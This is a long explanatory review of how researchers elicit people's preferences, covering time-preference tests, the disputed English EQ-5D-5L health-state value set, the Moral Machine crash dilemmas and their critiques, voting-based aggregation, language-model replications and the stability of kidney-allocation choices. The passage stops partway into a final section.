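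The first study compared three kinds of test in 181 people recruited online in the United States. One had a fixed set of choices, another adapted the choices to previous answers, and in the third, people filled in the later sum that they would value as much as the earlier one. Scores were reasonably stable whether people repeated the tests immediately or after a month, and the different tests agreed fairly well with one another. The scores were also associated with behaviour about as strongly as in earlier research, but their accuracy in predicting ten behaviours, including smoking, was close to zero.

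The small sample and self-reported behaviours could be expected to weaken prediction somewhat. The second study used a nationally representative American survey of 7,127 participants, a different time-preference test and 40 outcomes. Patience was significantly related to the outcomes but again predicted them poorly. The tests could still help an economist find out whether impatient groups smoke more on average, but they are a worse way for a doctor to identify smokers than asking patients directly.

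## The English health-state values that NICE did not adopt

Health services also rely on preference elicitation, and the answers affect which treatments patients can get. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether a new treatment is worth what it costs the health service. To compare a drug for arthritis with one for heart failure, NICE uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies the time a person lives by a number for their state of health. Full health counts as 1 and being dead as 0. These numbers come from a value set, which covers every health state that a questionnaire can describe. According to NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L*, a value set is based on asking the general public to judge how good or bad different states would be.

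NICE's preferred questionnaire, the EQ-5D, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version, 3L, has three levels of severity for each, and the newer 5L has five, from no problems to extreme problems. Researchers write a 5L state as five digits, so 11111 is full health and 55555 is the worst state. Five levels on five questions make 3,125 states, far too many to ask the public about one by one, so a value set needs a model as well as a survey.

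### Trading years for health

The main method is time trade-off, in which a respondent compares ten years in some state of health with a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the healthy life until the respondent finds the two equally good. If ten years in severe pain seem as good as seven healthy years, the state has a value of 7/10, or 0.7. A treatment that removed the pain for ten years would then gain 10 × (1 − 0.7) = 3 QALYs.

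This doesn't work for a state that the respondent considers worse than being dead, because even zero healthy years would be better than ten years of it. The interviewer then adds ten healthy years before the bad ones and asks how many healthy years, T, would be as good as the whole twenty-year life. The value is

v = (T − 10) / 10.

Someone who answers T = 4 would give up six of the ten healthy years to avoid the ten years in the health state, so the state's value is −0.6. T moves in half-year steps and cannot go below 0, so the lowest possible value is −1.

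Respondents also do a discrete choice task, in which they say which of two states is better and cannot call them equal. The task is quicker than time trade-off, but it does not show how much better one state is or how many years of life the difference is worth. Combining the two tasks in one model assumes procedure invariance, which failed for prices and choices in the betting experiments.

### The 2018 value set

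The Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, and the University of Sheffield began the study behind the English value set in 2012. According to the Office of Health Economics, it was one of the first to use a new protocol from the EuroQol Group, which develops the questionnaire. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2018) reports results from 996 members of the public, who each completed ten time trade-off tasks and seven discrete choice tasks in face-to-face interviews.

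The model starts at 1 for full health and subtracts a fixed amount for each problem at each level. There are five kinds of problem, each with four levels above "no problems", so there are 20 amounts to estimate. The model also sorts people into three hidden groups, which agree on the relative importance of the problems but differ in how much they mind ill health overall. To reflect this difference, it multiplies all 20 amounts by a separate constant for each group.

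The new values were higher than the 3L values and closer together, which greatly changes the estimated health gain from some treatments. Suppose a state is worth 0.3 in one value set and 0.5 in another. Restoring a patient in that state to full health for ten years gains 7 QALYs with the first value and 5 with the second. But keeping the patient alive in the same state for two more years gains 0.6 QALYs with the first and 1.0 with the second. *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England* (Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo, 2020) cites case studies in which switching to the new set cut the estimated health gain from a treatment by up to 87 per cent.

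### What the quality assurance found in the answers

Because the value set might influence hundreds of decisions over decades, the Department of Health and Social Care commissioned an independent check from the Economic Evaluation Policy Research Unit, where Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo worked. They received the individual answers and 82 files of statistical code, and read the code line by line.

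Many of the answers looked odd. The reviewers expected respondents to value state A above state B whenever A was better in some respect and worse in none. They also looked for signs of low effort, such as repeating a few answers.

| What the respondent did | All respondents | After the study team's exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Valued some milder state no higher than the worst state | 67% | 64% |
| Valued some milder state below the worst state | 29% | 26% |
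| Gave fewer than five different answers in ten tasks | 31% | 26% |
| Answered only in whole years | 36% | 35% |
| Broke the expected order, ties included, in more than a fifth of tasks | 52% | 47% |

*The study team excluded 88 people and gave special treatment to some answers from another 308.*

Between 52 and 94 per cent of respondents gave at least one problematic answer, depending on which oddities count as serious. Over half said they had trouble deciding when the two lives were equally good, but people who reported difficulty were less likely to give problematic answers. Hernandez Alava and colleagues suggest that people who took the task seriously found it hard, while those who rushed could truthfully call it easy. If so, asking people whether they understood a task is a poor way to find out who did it badly.

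The reviewers could not check the discrete choices in the same way. The designers had left out every pair in which one state was plainly better, so no answer could be wrong. Holt and Laury's list of lotteries, by contrast, ends with such a pair. Leaving these pairs out saves questions whose answers should be obvious, but it also means that reviewers cannot tell from the answers which respondents chose at random.

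Hernandez Alava and colleagues also criticised the survey because people valued only 86 of the 3,125 states by time trade-off. This seems a weaker objection, because a model with 20 amounts does not need an answer for every state if problems add up as it assumes. But if severe pain is worse for someone who is also severely depressed than for someone who isn't, the model will give that combination the wrong value, and the error is harder to detect with few states in the survey.

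### What it found in the model

The study team estimated the model by simulation, which generates a long series of values for each quantity. These values should settle into a stable pattern before anyone uses them, but Hernandez Alava and colleagues found clear signs that they had not. One reason was a missing restriction on the three groups' constants. Without it, doubling every constant and halving all 20 amounts leaves the predictions unchanged, so the data fit both versions equally well. Another reason was that the team had written each amount as the square of another number to keep it from going below zero. Since 3 and −3 have the same square, the simulation could jump between positive and negative values indefinitely. The reviewers added the restriction and ran 60,000 rounds instead of the original 7,000, but the values still did not settle.

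The reviewers also objected to the model treating answers near 1 as censored, meaning that the true value may be higher than the one recorded. No state can be better than full health, which has a value of 1, so they argued that this would push up the values of mild states.

The study team's own figures partly support this objection. *The EQ-5D-5L Value Set for England* (van Hout, Mulhern and colleagues, 2020), the team's reply to the review, compares the model with the answers for the five mildest states and reports no bias. Yet for all five, the model's value is 0.05 to 0.08 above the average answer. For slight problems with self-care and no other problems, the average answer was 0.867 and the model's value was 0.950. Curing this for a year would gain 0.13 QALYs by the average answer and 0.05 by the model.

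The model's values are close to the median answer, which was 0.95 for all five states. Van Hout and colleagues argue that averages are misleading here because mistakes near the top of the scale can only lower them. This is reasonable if the low answers are mistakes, but the average should include them if they come from people who strongly dislike even slight problems. The answers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

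### The authors' reply

Van Hout and colleagues argue that many of the supposed anomalies may be real preferences. A person who would not give up even six months of life to avoid slight trouble walking will value that state at 1, the same as full health. Someone who gives 44444 the lowest possible value, −1, has to give 55555 the same value. And someone who cares mainly about length of life might value the worst state at 0.8, which leaves only five possible answers between 0.8 and 1 inclusive. Rounding to whole years does little harm if people round up as often as down.

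These arguments explain the ties and repeated answers better than they explain the reversals. Even after exclusions, 26 per cent of respondents valued at least one milder state below the worst one. That is hard to understand as a preference, though one mistake in ten tasks is enough to put someone in this group.

In their reply, van Hout and colleagues also dispute the comparison with the older 3L survey. Hernandez Alava and colleagues found that 47 per cent of 5L respondents, against 24 per cent of 3L respondents, broke the expected order in more than a fifth of tasks. But their 3L figure excluded people whom the earlier researchers had dropped. When van Hout and colleagues counted everyone in both surveys, 75.2 per cent of 3L respondents and 56.7 per cent of 5L respondents were inconsistent at least once. The 3L respondents valued twelve states instead of ten, so they had more chances to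 be inconsistent. Which survey looks worse depends on the definition of inconsistency, and the large gap reported in the review's abstract is less certain than it appears.

To show that the errors cancelled out, van Hout and colleagues plotted the differences between the answers and the model's predictions, and found that they were spread almost evenly around zero. This is weak evidence, because the model was fitted to those same answers. If careless respondents had pushed every value up by 0.1, the model's predictions would have risen too, and the differences would still have centred on zero.

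Their evidence from other models and tasks is better. Several models, including some with no hidden groups, gave very similar values, so one simulation's failure to converge probably did not distort the results much. Time trade-off and discrete choice also gave similar weights to the five kinds of problem, even though careless time trade-off answers would not affect the discrete choice results in the same way. Their evidence also includes similarities with value sets from Canada, the Netherlands and Spain, but those studies used the same early version of the protocol, so a fault in it could have affected all of them.

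The study team knew that some of its data were poor and had excluded or adjusted the worst cases. As a check, it reported that more severe states generally received lower values, but averages can show this pattern even when many individuals answer carelessly. The model could not reveal a problem with the order either, because its squared terms forced more severe levels to have lower values. Journal reviewers normally see neither the data nor the code. Hernandez Alava and colleagues had both, so they could count the odd answers that remained after the exclusions, rerun the simulation and discover that the discrete choices contained no test of understanding.

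### NICE's decision and the new quality controls

In 2019, NICE commissioned advice from four independent experts, with a grant from EuroQol. One of them, Fiebig, thought that some of the criticisms applied to this kind of study in general and that others were potentially more serious (*Expert evaluation of EQ-5D-5L*, 2019). Fiebig expected the answer to lie somewhere between the two sides. NICE decided not to use the value set, citing concerns about both the data and the modelling that were raised in the experts' reports and the quality assurance.

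NICE's *Position statement* let researchers keep collecting 5L answers from patients but told them to convert the answers to 3L values, using a mapping that van Hout and others had published in 2012. The mapping estimates the 3L value for each 5L state. Van Hout and colleagues complained that this lost the extra detail of the new questionnaire. It also kept in use a value set that was based on interviews from the early 1990s and had never had a formal quality assurance of its own. The mapping kept new decisions consistent with old ones, but nobody had shown that the 3L values were more accurate.

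EuroQol had meanwhile found serious data problems in several early studies, including the English one. According to Hernandez Alava and colleagues, EuroQol stopped work on new value sets for a year and substantially revised the protocol. The revised protocol includes checks on interviewers while the survey is running. These checks cover whether interviewers explain the questions about states worse than death, how long they spend on the practice example, and how quickly their respondents finish. They also flag interviews in which the respondent values the worst state well above a milder one. A supervisor can then retrain an interviewer or stop using their data.

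Checking interviewers makes sense because one person who rushes the explanation can spoil dozens of interviews. Excluding inconsistent respondents afterwards removes only those who contradict themselves, and it can't recover what they would have said after a proper explanation. But monitoring interviewers doesn't fix a confusing questionnaire. Hernandez Alava and colleagues mention that English speakers may not be sure whether "extreme" problems are worse than "severe" ones, which would produce reversals however good the interviewer was.

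### The new UK value set

The replacement value set was not published until 24 March 2026 (Walker, 2026, *New EQ-5D-5L value set for the UK*). It is based on valuations by 1,200 people (Cytel, *The What, When, and Why of the Changes to NICE Methods*) and covers the whole UK, not only England. This time the project had a steering group and a separate team to check data quality, and its quality assurance was complete when NICE proposed to adopt the results.

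NICE (2026) consulted the public from 15 April to 13 May. It proposed to reverse the mapping, so that researchers with 3L answers would convert them to 5L values. Evaluations that had already started would keep the old method. On 27 August, NICE confirmed that it would adopt the new set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an account from the trade association for drug companies.

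The new value set tends to make treatments that mainly extend life look better value and those that only improve quality of life look worse. NICE's impact assessment applied the set to 39 past decisions, chosen to reflect a range of diseases but not to be representative. NICE acknowledged that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, because their treatments may become less cost-effective.

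The rejected English set had favoured life-extending treatments over the others in the same way. Van Hout and colleagues had predicted that any new set would differ from the 3L values, which covered an unusually wide range and rated many states as worse than death. So the poor data in the English study probably don't explain the direction of the change. This does not settle the size of the change, which can determine whether a particular drug is worth its price.

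### Adolescents and other countries

Adults supply most health-state values, even for treatments given to children. Crump, Lau and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents*, tried to get values from young people. In an online survey, 144 Americans, mostly aged 12 to 17, valued states from perfect health to very poor health. They used time trade-off, a rating scale and the standard gamble, in which respondents state what risk of a very bad outcome they would accept for a chance of perfect health. A week later, 103 of them repeated the survey.

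The researchers measured agreement between the two occasions with Kendall's tau-a, which takes every possible pair of people and checks whether the one with the higher answer the first time also has the higher answer the second time:

tau-a = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

A score of 1 means complete agreement, and random answers score about 0. Scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.40 across the three methods, and from 0.22 to 0.38 for time trade-off. Only 9 to 50 per cent of the rankings, depending on the method, matched the order from best state to worst. Yet 66 per cent of the adolescents called time trade-off very easy, which fits the English finding that people don't always do a task well when they find it easy.

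Some of the low scores may result from how the statistic handles ties. Two people who give the same answer count in the total but not as a pair in the same order, so a state that most people value alike gets a low score even if nobody changes their mind. The lowest score, 0.20, was for perfect health on the rating scale, where many people should have given the top mark both times. But ties would not explain the rankings that put the states in the wrong order. Crump and colleagues had no adults for comparison, paid $1 per survey, and used a slider instead of an interviewer, so the format may explain the results as much as the respondents' age does.

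Values also differ between countries. In *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, Kharroubi, Beyh and colleagues (2020) asked 126 adults at the American University of Beirut to value states from another health questionnaire by standard gamble, following the method of an earlier UK study. One moderately bad state had an average value of 0.791 in Beirut and 0.513 in the UK. If a £50,000 treatment restored someone in that state to full health for ten years, it would gain 2.1 QALYs with the Lebanese value, at about £24,000 per QALY, and 4.9 with the UK value, at about £10,000 per QALY.

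The answers in Beirut were fairly repeatable. When the researchers interviewed 21 people again a few weeks later, the average value had hardly changed, and the two sets of answers had an intraclass correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement. However, six of the 21 changed their minds about which of two very bad states was worse. The gap with the UK is therefore too large to be explained by chance changes between interviews, but it may not reflect a difference between the two countries as a whole, because nearly 89 per cent of the sample had a degree, compared with about 14 per cent of the Lebanese population.

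Nobody in Beirut gave the worst state a value below 0.1, whereas some people in the UK study put it as low as −0.98. Kharroubi and colleagues could not explain why none of the Beirut values fell below zero. People in Lebanon may see severe illness as more bearable, or they may be less willing to tell an interviewer that a life is worse than death. If they are less willing to say so, the question lacks measurement invariance, and part of the gap in QALYs would come from that reluctance.

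## The Moral Machine's crash dilemmas

The studies behind health-state values interviewed about a thousand people each, which limits how many features they can vary and how many countries they can compare. The Moral Machine, a website launched at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in June 2016, avoided both limits by letting any visitor choose whom a self-driving car should kill in an accident it cannot avoid. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million choices by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The researchers hoped the answers would inform the rules for programming self-driving cars.

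### One crash, two outcomes

In each dilemma, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills one group of up to five characters, and if it swerves, it kills another. Visitors see a drawing of each outcome and click on the one they prefer. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. This is a forced choice, meaning that visitors cannot rate the outcomes as equally good or decline to choose.

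The site varied nine attributes. Six describe the characters: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the car has to swerve to spare a group, whether the group are passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. A session had 13 dilemmas, two for each of the six character attributes and one random. The site set the other three attributes at random in each dilemma.

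This randomisation let the researchers isolate each attribute's effect. Their measure, the average marginal component effect (AMCE), is the probability that people spare characters with an attribute minus the probability that they spare characters with the opposite one, averaged over everything else that varied. The AMCE for age was 0.49. When one group is young and the other old, the two probabilities sum to 1, so people spared the young about 75 per cent of the time. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. People also tended to spare characters who were crossing legally, of higher status, fit or female.

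An AMCE does not show how many people hold a preference. A value of 0.49 could mean that everyone spares the young three times out of four, or that 49 per cent of people always spare the young and the rest ignore age. Two age dilemmas per session are too few to show which pattern any one person follows. The site also drew on about 26 million possible dilemmas, so almost nobody saw the same one twice, and the data cannot show whether people would give the same answer again. Researchers have measured this consistency in choices about who should get a kidney.

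### Who took part

Only 27 per cent of the roughly 586,000 players who gave usable personal details were women. Most players who answered the survey had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. To test whether this skew affected the results, Awad and colleagues reweighted their American respondents to match census data on gender, age, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small effect of being a passenger or a pedestrian. The researchers also split players by six characteristics, including politics and religion, and found no group that reversed any of the nine preferences.

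These checks are reassuring about the characteristics the researchers measured. But reweighting assumes, for example, that the older women who played think like those who didn't, and people who seek out a website about self-driving cars may be unusual in other ways. The researchers reported the reweighting only for the United States.

Comparisons between countries need further assumptions. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, standardised their nine average marginal component effects (AMCEs) and used an algorithm to group countries with similar estimates. The resulting clusters were Western (North America and much of Europe), Eastern (including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and Southern (Latin America, France and some territories with French influence). The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in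 the Southern one, which also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people.

Standardised scores make these differences look larger than they are, because they show only how a country compares with others. According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), Japan had the weakest preference of all 130 countries for saving more lives, so it scores 0 on a scale from the weakest country to the strongest. But its AMCE was 0.374, which means Japanese players still spared the larger group about 69 per cent of the time.

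Self-selection could distort these comparisons because a website in ten languages probably reaches a narrower section of society in some countries than in others. If the same sort of person played everywhere, the bias would be similar in each country and do little harm. Uneven reach could exaggerate the differences between countries, or hide them, since young people with internet access in Cairo and Berlin may have more in common than Egyptians and Germans in general. Small samples add noise. In a country with 101 players who each finished one session, the age effect depends mainly on about 200 choices and has a margin of error of about ±0.12.

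Some evidence suggests that the clusters are more than noise. The more a country differed culturally from the United States in the World Values Survey, the more its players' choices tended to differ from those of American players (a correlation of 0.49). The clusters also reappeared among people who had looked only at the pictures, so differences in translation probably don't explain them. This evidence doesn't show that a country's players represent its population, and Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the data as the final word.

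### A third option

Germany's official 2017 guidelines prohibit distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that most people agree with this principle and that the Moral Machine had given them no way to express it. In their first study, they randomly assigned 2,352 people, from samples chosen to resemble the American and British populations, to one of two versions of a questionnaire. In one version, people had to choose, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or women to save men. In the other, they could also answer that cars should treat the lives of men and women equally.

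When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7 per cent chose women. When equal treatment was also an option, 97.9 per cent chose it, so at most 2.1 per cent chose to save women. Equal treatment was the most common answer to seven of the eight questions. The exception was whether to save more lives or fewer. In another study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. Of these, 89.9 per cent chose the car that used only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, over the one that also used age, gender and status.

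Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the site had made people choose between black and white victims. The answers might have revealed racial bias, but that would not mean people want cars to discriminate by race.

In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues object that the word "kill" appears in both unequal options but not in the equal one. They say equal treatment could just as accurately be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray's second study had worded the equal option more neutrally, saying that the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. This wording reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. Support was still 92.6 per cent for gender and 84.7 per cent for status, so loaded wording explains only part of the result.

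The reply also argues that players who thought age should not count could have ignored it, and it would then have had no effect on the results. They could have done so, but Bigman and Gray's figures suggest that most people don't. If the 97.9 per cent who favour equal treatment had ignored gender in the forced version, they would have split about evenly, and at most 51 per cent of all answers would have saved women, but 87.7 per cent did. Many people who want cars to ignore gender apparently still prefer to save the woman if they have to choose. Moral Machine players could decide by other features, such as the number of lives, which may be why gender had a smaller effect there.

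Awad and colleagues had also let players ask for equal treatment. After a session, players could adjust a slider for each attribute, where the midpoint meant that the attribute should make no difference. Among the 585,531 who moved at least one slider, the midpoint was the most common position for gender and fitness, which agrees with Bigman and Gray. It was not the most common position for species, number of lives, age or crossing legally. On social status, players favoured higher-status characters in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment on the slider.

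The site set each slider in advance to an estimate based on the player's own choices, so the sliders are not an independent test of those choices. The results were similar when the researchers counted only the sliders that players had moved. But a starting point can influence where people stop, much as the size of the prize seems to influence the price people put on a bet. The sliders may therefore overstate how far people endorse their choices.

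The main remaining disagreement is about age, and it may depend on what people take "equally" to mean. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that an instruction to treat people equally does not specify what a car should do. They asked 102 people about age, gender and status, replacing equal treatment with three specific rules: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Staying on course was the most popular, with 76 per cent choosing it over saving a particular kind of person, compared with 67 per cent for random choice and 61 per cent for alternation.

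| Third option | Chosen for gender | Chosen for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 89.5% | 41.2% |

*The first two rows give results from Bigman and Gray, and the third gives averages over the three rules from Paulo and colleagues.*

The samples differ and the last is small, so wording may not explain the whole decline. Still, a large majority rejected distinctions by gender under every wording, while the majority view on distinctions by age reversed between wordings.

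The Moral Machine seems to be decent evidence of how much weight people give to different features when they have to choose, but poor evidence of the policies they would endorse. The preference for saving more lives held up under every method used to test it. Most people reject policies that favor some people over others by gender or status, even though their forced choices imply those preferences. Neither the forced choices nor the surveys with a third option settle what people want on age.

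### From answers to a decision system

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 Moral Machine comparisons by 1,303,778 people to build a rule for how a car should choose between victims, including in dilemmas that nobody has answered. They argue that where there are no agreed ethical principles, a system can combine people's opinions, but only once technical and legal solutions have run out. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises this use of the data because the website's stated purpose was to describe preferences.

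The system represents each outcome by 23 numbers, including a count of each of the 20 kinds of character. Each voter has a weight for each number, and the score of an outcome is the sum of the numbers multiplied by their weights. If β stands for a voter's weights, the probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. This is a Thurstone model, a random-utility model that works much like the Bradley–Terry model. After estimating the weights of all 1.3 million voters, the researchers average them. In an emergency, the car would score the available outcomes with the average weights and choose the highest. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that many common voting rules, applied to the averaged model, would accept the same outcome.

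The reported accuracy for dilemmas with two outcomes is 98.2 per cent. This figure measures how often the averaged model's decisions match a simulated vote among the individual models, not whether those models describe real people. Testing that would require held-out accuracy, the share of choices not used in fitting that a model predicts correctly. The individual models are the weak part, because each has 23 weights estimated from about 14 choices. In a simulation with 20 features, the winner predicted from the estimated weights was correct only 74.6 per cent of the time, even with 30 choices per voter.

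Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 choices may be too few, but expect averaging the weights to cancel out much of the noise. Averaging does cancel out random errors, but it preserves distortions that most voters share, such as the one that forced choice produces for gender. The final step also turns slight preferences into fixed rules. If women have a slightly higher average weight than men, the car will kill the man whenever everything else is equal, even if only 55 per cent of people would have chosen that.

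Averaging also affects minorities. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyse a simplified population of two groups whose members all agree among themselves. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow of the same length, and the angle θ between the arrows shows how much the groups disagree. If the minority's share of the population is α, the average arrow lies at an angle φ from the majority's, where

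tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ).

When dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, the minority wins a share φ/θ of the disputed ones. A 30 per cent minority wins about 26 per cent of disputes when the two groups' arrows are at right angles, but only about 13 per cent when the groups disagree more and the angle is 150 degrees.

Whether this is unfair depends on the standard. A separate majority vote on each dilemma would give this minority nothing, so averaging gives it more than voting would, but less than its proportional share. Feffer and colleagues also show that the majority can misreport its weights so that the average matches its true preferences exactly. Whenever the two groups' strategies reach a stable equilibrium, the majority wins every dispute. Visitors to a website had little reason to answer strategically, but people who knew that their answers would control cars might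 do so. Using the weights of one person picked at random would give the minority its proportional share and remove the incentive to lie, but many people would object to leaving such decisions to chance.

### The same dilemmas for language models

Researchers have also put these dilemmas to language models. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) was an early example. A prompt in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes the two groups in words, including details such as "1 large woman", and tells the model to answer with one word. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gave most models 10,000 such scenarios and calculated the same nine AMCEs as for people. The distance between a model's values m and the human values h is

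d = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²].

According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), larger models agree closely with average human preferences but apply them more strongly, almost deterministically. A model that always spares the young has an age effect of 1, compared with 0.49 for people. But the human figure averages over millions of players, many of whom may also have followed fixed rules, so such a model may be extreme compared with the average and still resemble many individual players. The format could also contribute to the gap, since models read a description while most people looked at pictures, and the effects were larger among players who opened the written description.

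Multilingual studies compare models' answers with those of people in particular countries. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tested 19 models in more than 100 languages and found that their agreement with human answers varied considerably by language. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) describes most of these models' agreement with countries' preferences as weak. A prompt's language only roughly indicates a country, because many countries can share a language. The Moral Machine ran in only ten languages, so it has no human answers in most of the languages tested.

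Another approach is to tell the model what kind of person to imitate. The same 2026 paper cites evidence that assigning a model a characteristic, especially a political view, changes its moral choices much more than having that characteristic changes a person's. A model told to answer as a conservative may therefore exaggerate how conservatives' answers differ from other people's.

Even close agreement with the players would show only that a model reproduces the average forced choices of a self-selected group. It would not show that the model follows a policy they endorse, because their choices and preferred policies differ on gender and status. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that some models often refused to choose in initial tests, which it attributes to safety mechanisms. Requiring a one-word answer removes these refusals from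 the data, just as the website's two pictures gave players no way to choose equal treatment. GPT-4o's apparent exchange rates between human lives also depend on whether the model can say that it is indifferent.

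## Kidney allocation: the same people asked the same questions again

The Moral Machine's data cannot show whether players would give the same answers if asked again. A group centred on Duke University has tested this with a different moral choice, asking people who should get a kidney when only one is available. The group's first survey asked each person each question only once.

### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

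Some kidney patients have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but whose kidney is incompatible. A kidney exchange lets these pairs swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and the standard algorithm then picks one arbitrarily. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) proposes using the public's preferences to break these ties.

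The researchers first asked 100 people online which patient characteristics a policy should consider and which it should ignore, a step the Moral Machine did not include. The most common suggestions were age (80 responses), health problems thought to be within a person's control, such as those caused by drinking (53), and general health (44). The instructions used age as an example, which gave it an advantage.

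In the main survey, patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. This gave eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs, and 289 people judged every pair. Freedman and colleagues then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gave each kind of patient a positive score. A patient's chance of being chosen over another is their score divided by the sum of both scores. The otherwise healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24, which implies that people would choose the first about 81 per cent of the time. The 70-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission scored 0.003.

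The scores describe only how reliably people choose one patient over another. As Freedman and colleagues point out, a score four times as high does not mean that a patient's life is four times as important. The survey also had no question about whether two favoured patients should outweigh three others, so the researchers used the scores only to choose between solutions with the same number of transplants.

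In simulations of five years of exchanges, the standard algorithm found a match for about 62 per cent of patients of every kind. The new algorithm matched about the same share overall, but the most favoured kind were matched nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Most of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order made almost no difference, so even large errors in the gaps between scores matter little if the order is right. Freedman and colleagues presented the algorithm as a proof of concept and did not recommend using their scores on real patients.

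### Ten sessions in two weeks

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session. Two others were attention checks, for example including a patient who would lose a decade of life from the transplant, and the rest were random. The researchers changed the order of the features and each patient's side of the screen to make repeated pairs harder to recognise.

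Study One described patients by four features and analysed answers from 19 people, and Study Two used five features and analysed answers from 52. Both studies excluded recruits who had answered fewer than half of the questions. In Study Two, each repeated pair appeared twice per session, so someone who finished all ten sessions judged it 20 times.

Response stability is the share of repeats on which a person gives their own more frequent answer. Someone who chooses patient A 16 times out of 20 has a stability of 80 per cent. The lowest possible figure is 50 per cent, but someone who tossed a coin every time would average about 59 per cent over 20 repeats, because the tosses usually wouldn't split evenly. With only six repeats, the same person would average 66 per cent. Stability figures based on few repeats are therefore inflated.

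Three of the repeated pairs in Study Two were easy, and people's average stability on them was at least 99 per cent. The other three were contested:

| Contested pair | Share choosing the more popular patient | Average stability | Average time, usual answer | Average time, changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63% | 85.8% | 10.0 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| Second | 53% | 86.4% | 9.1 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
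| Third | 72% | 87.9% | 9.1 seconds | 12.4 seconds |

*A changed answer is one that differs from the answer the same person gave more often.*

In the second pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependant and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work after the transplant. Individual stability on the contested pairs ranged from 50 to 100 per cent, and only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six repeated pairs.

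Carelessness does not explain these results well. The same people were almost perfectly consistent on the easy pairs, and they took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. Accidental clicks are also an unlikely explanation, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

People seem instead to waver when they find the two patients about equally deserving. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave each feature and used those weights to score the patients. On the contested pairs, answers were more stable when the person's scores for the two patients were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). The estimates relied partly on the repeated answers whose stability they were meant to explain, but a later study avoided this problem and found the same relationship.

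### Whether instability can change the majority

In the second contested pair, A won 52.9 per cent of the choices. Boerstler and colleagues argue that this result is hard to be certain of because people change their answers about 14 per cent of the time. The effect of these changes depends on who makes them. If supporters of A and B are equally likely to change their answers, random changes can be expected to shrink A's majority but not to reverse it, and the figures imply that about 54 per cent of people usually prefer A.

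It is a bigger problem when one group answers less consistently than the other. Suppose 55 per cent of people usually prefer A but choose it only 75 per cent of the time, while the other 45 per cent prefer B and choose it 95 per cent of the time. A then receives 0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.05, or 43.5 per cent of the choices, and loses. Asking the same people the same questions again would show that most of them usually prefer A, whereas surveying more people would only give the same result more precisely.

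It is less obvious that A should win in this case, since A's supporters are closer to indifference. But a one-time survey cannot distinguish a majority with weak preferences from a minority, and the kidney-exchange algorithm depends on the order of the scores.

### Models of the same person on different days

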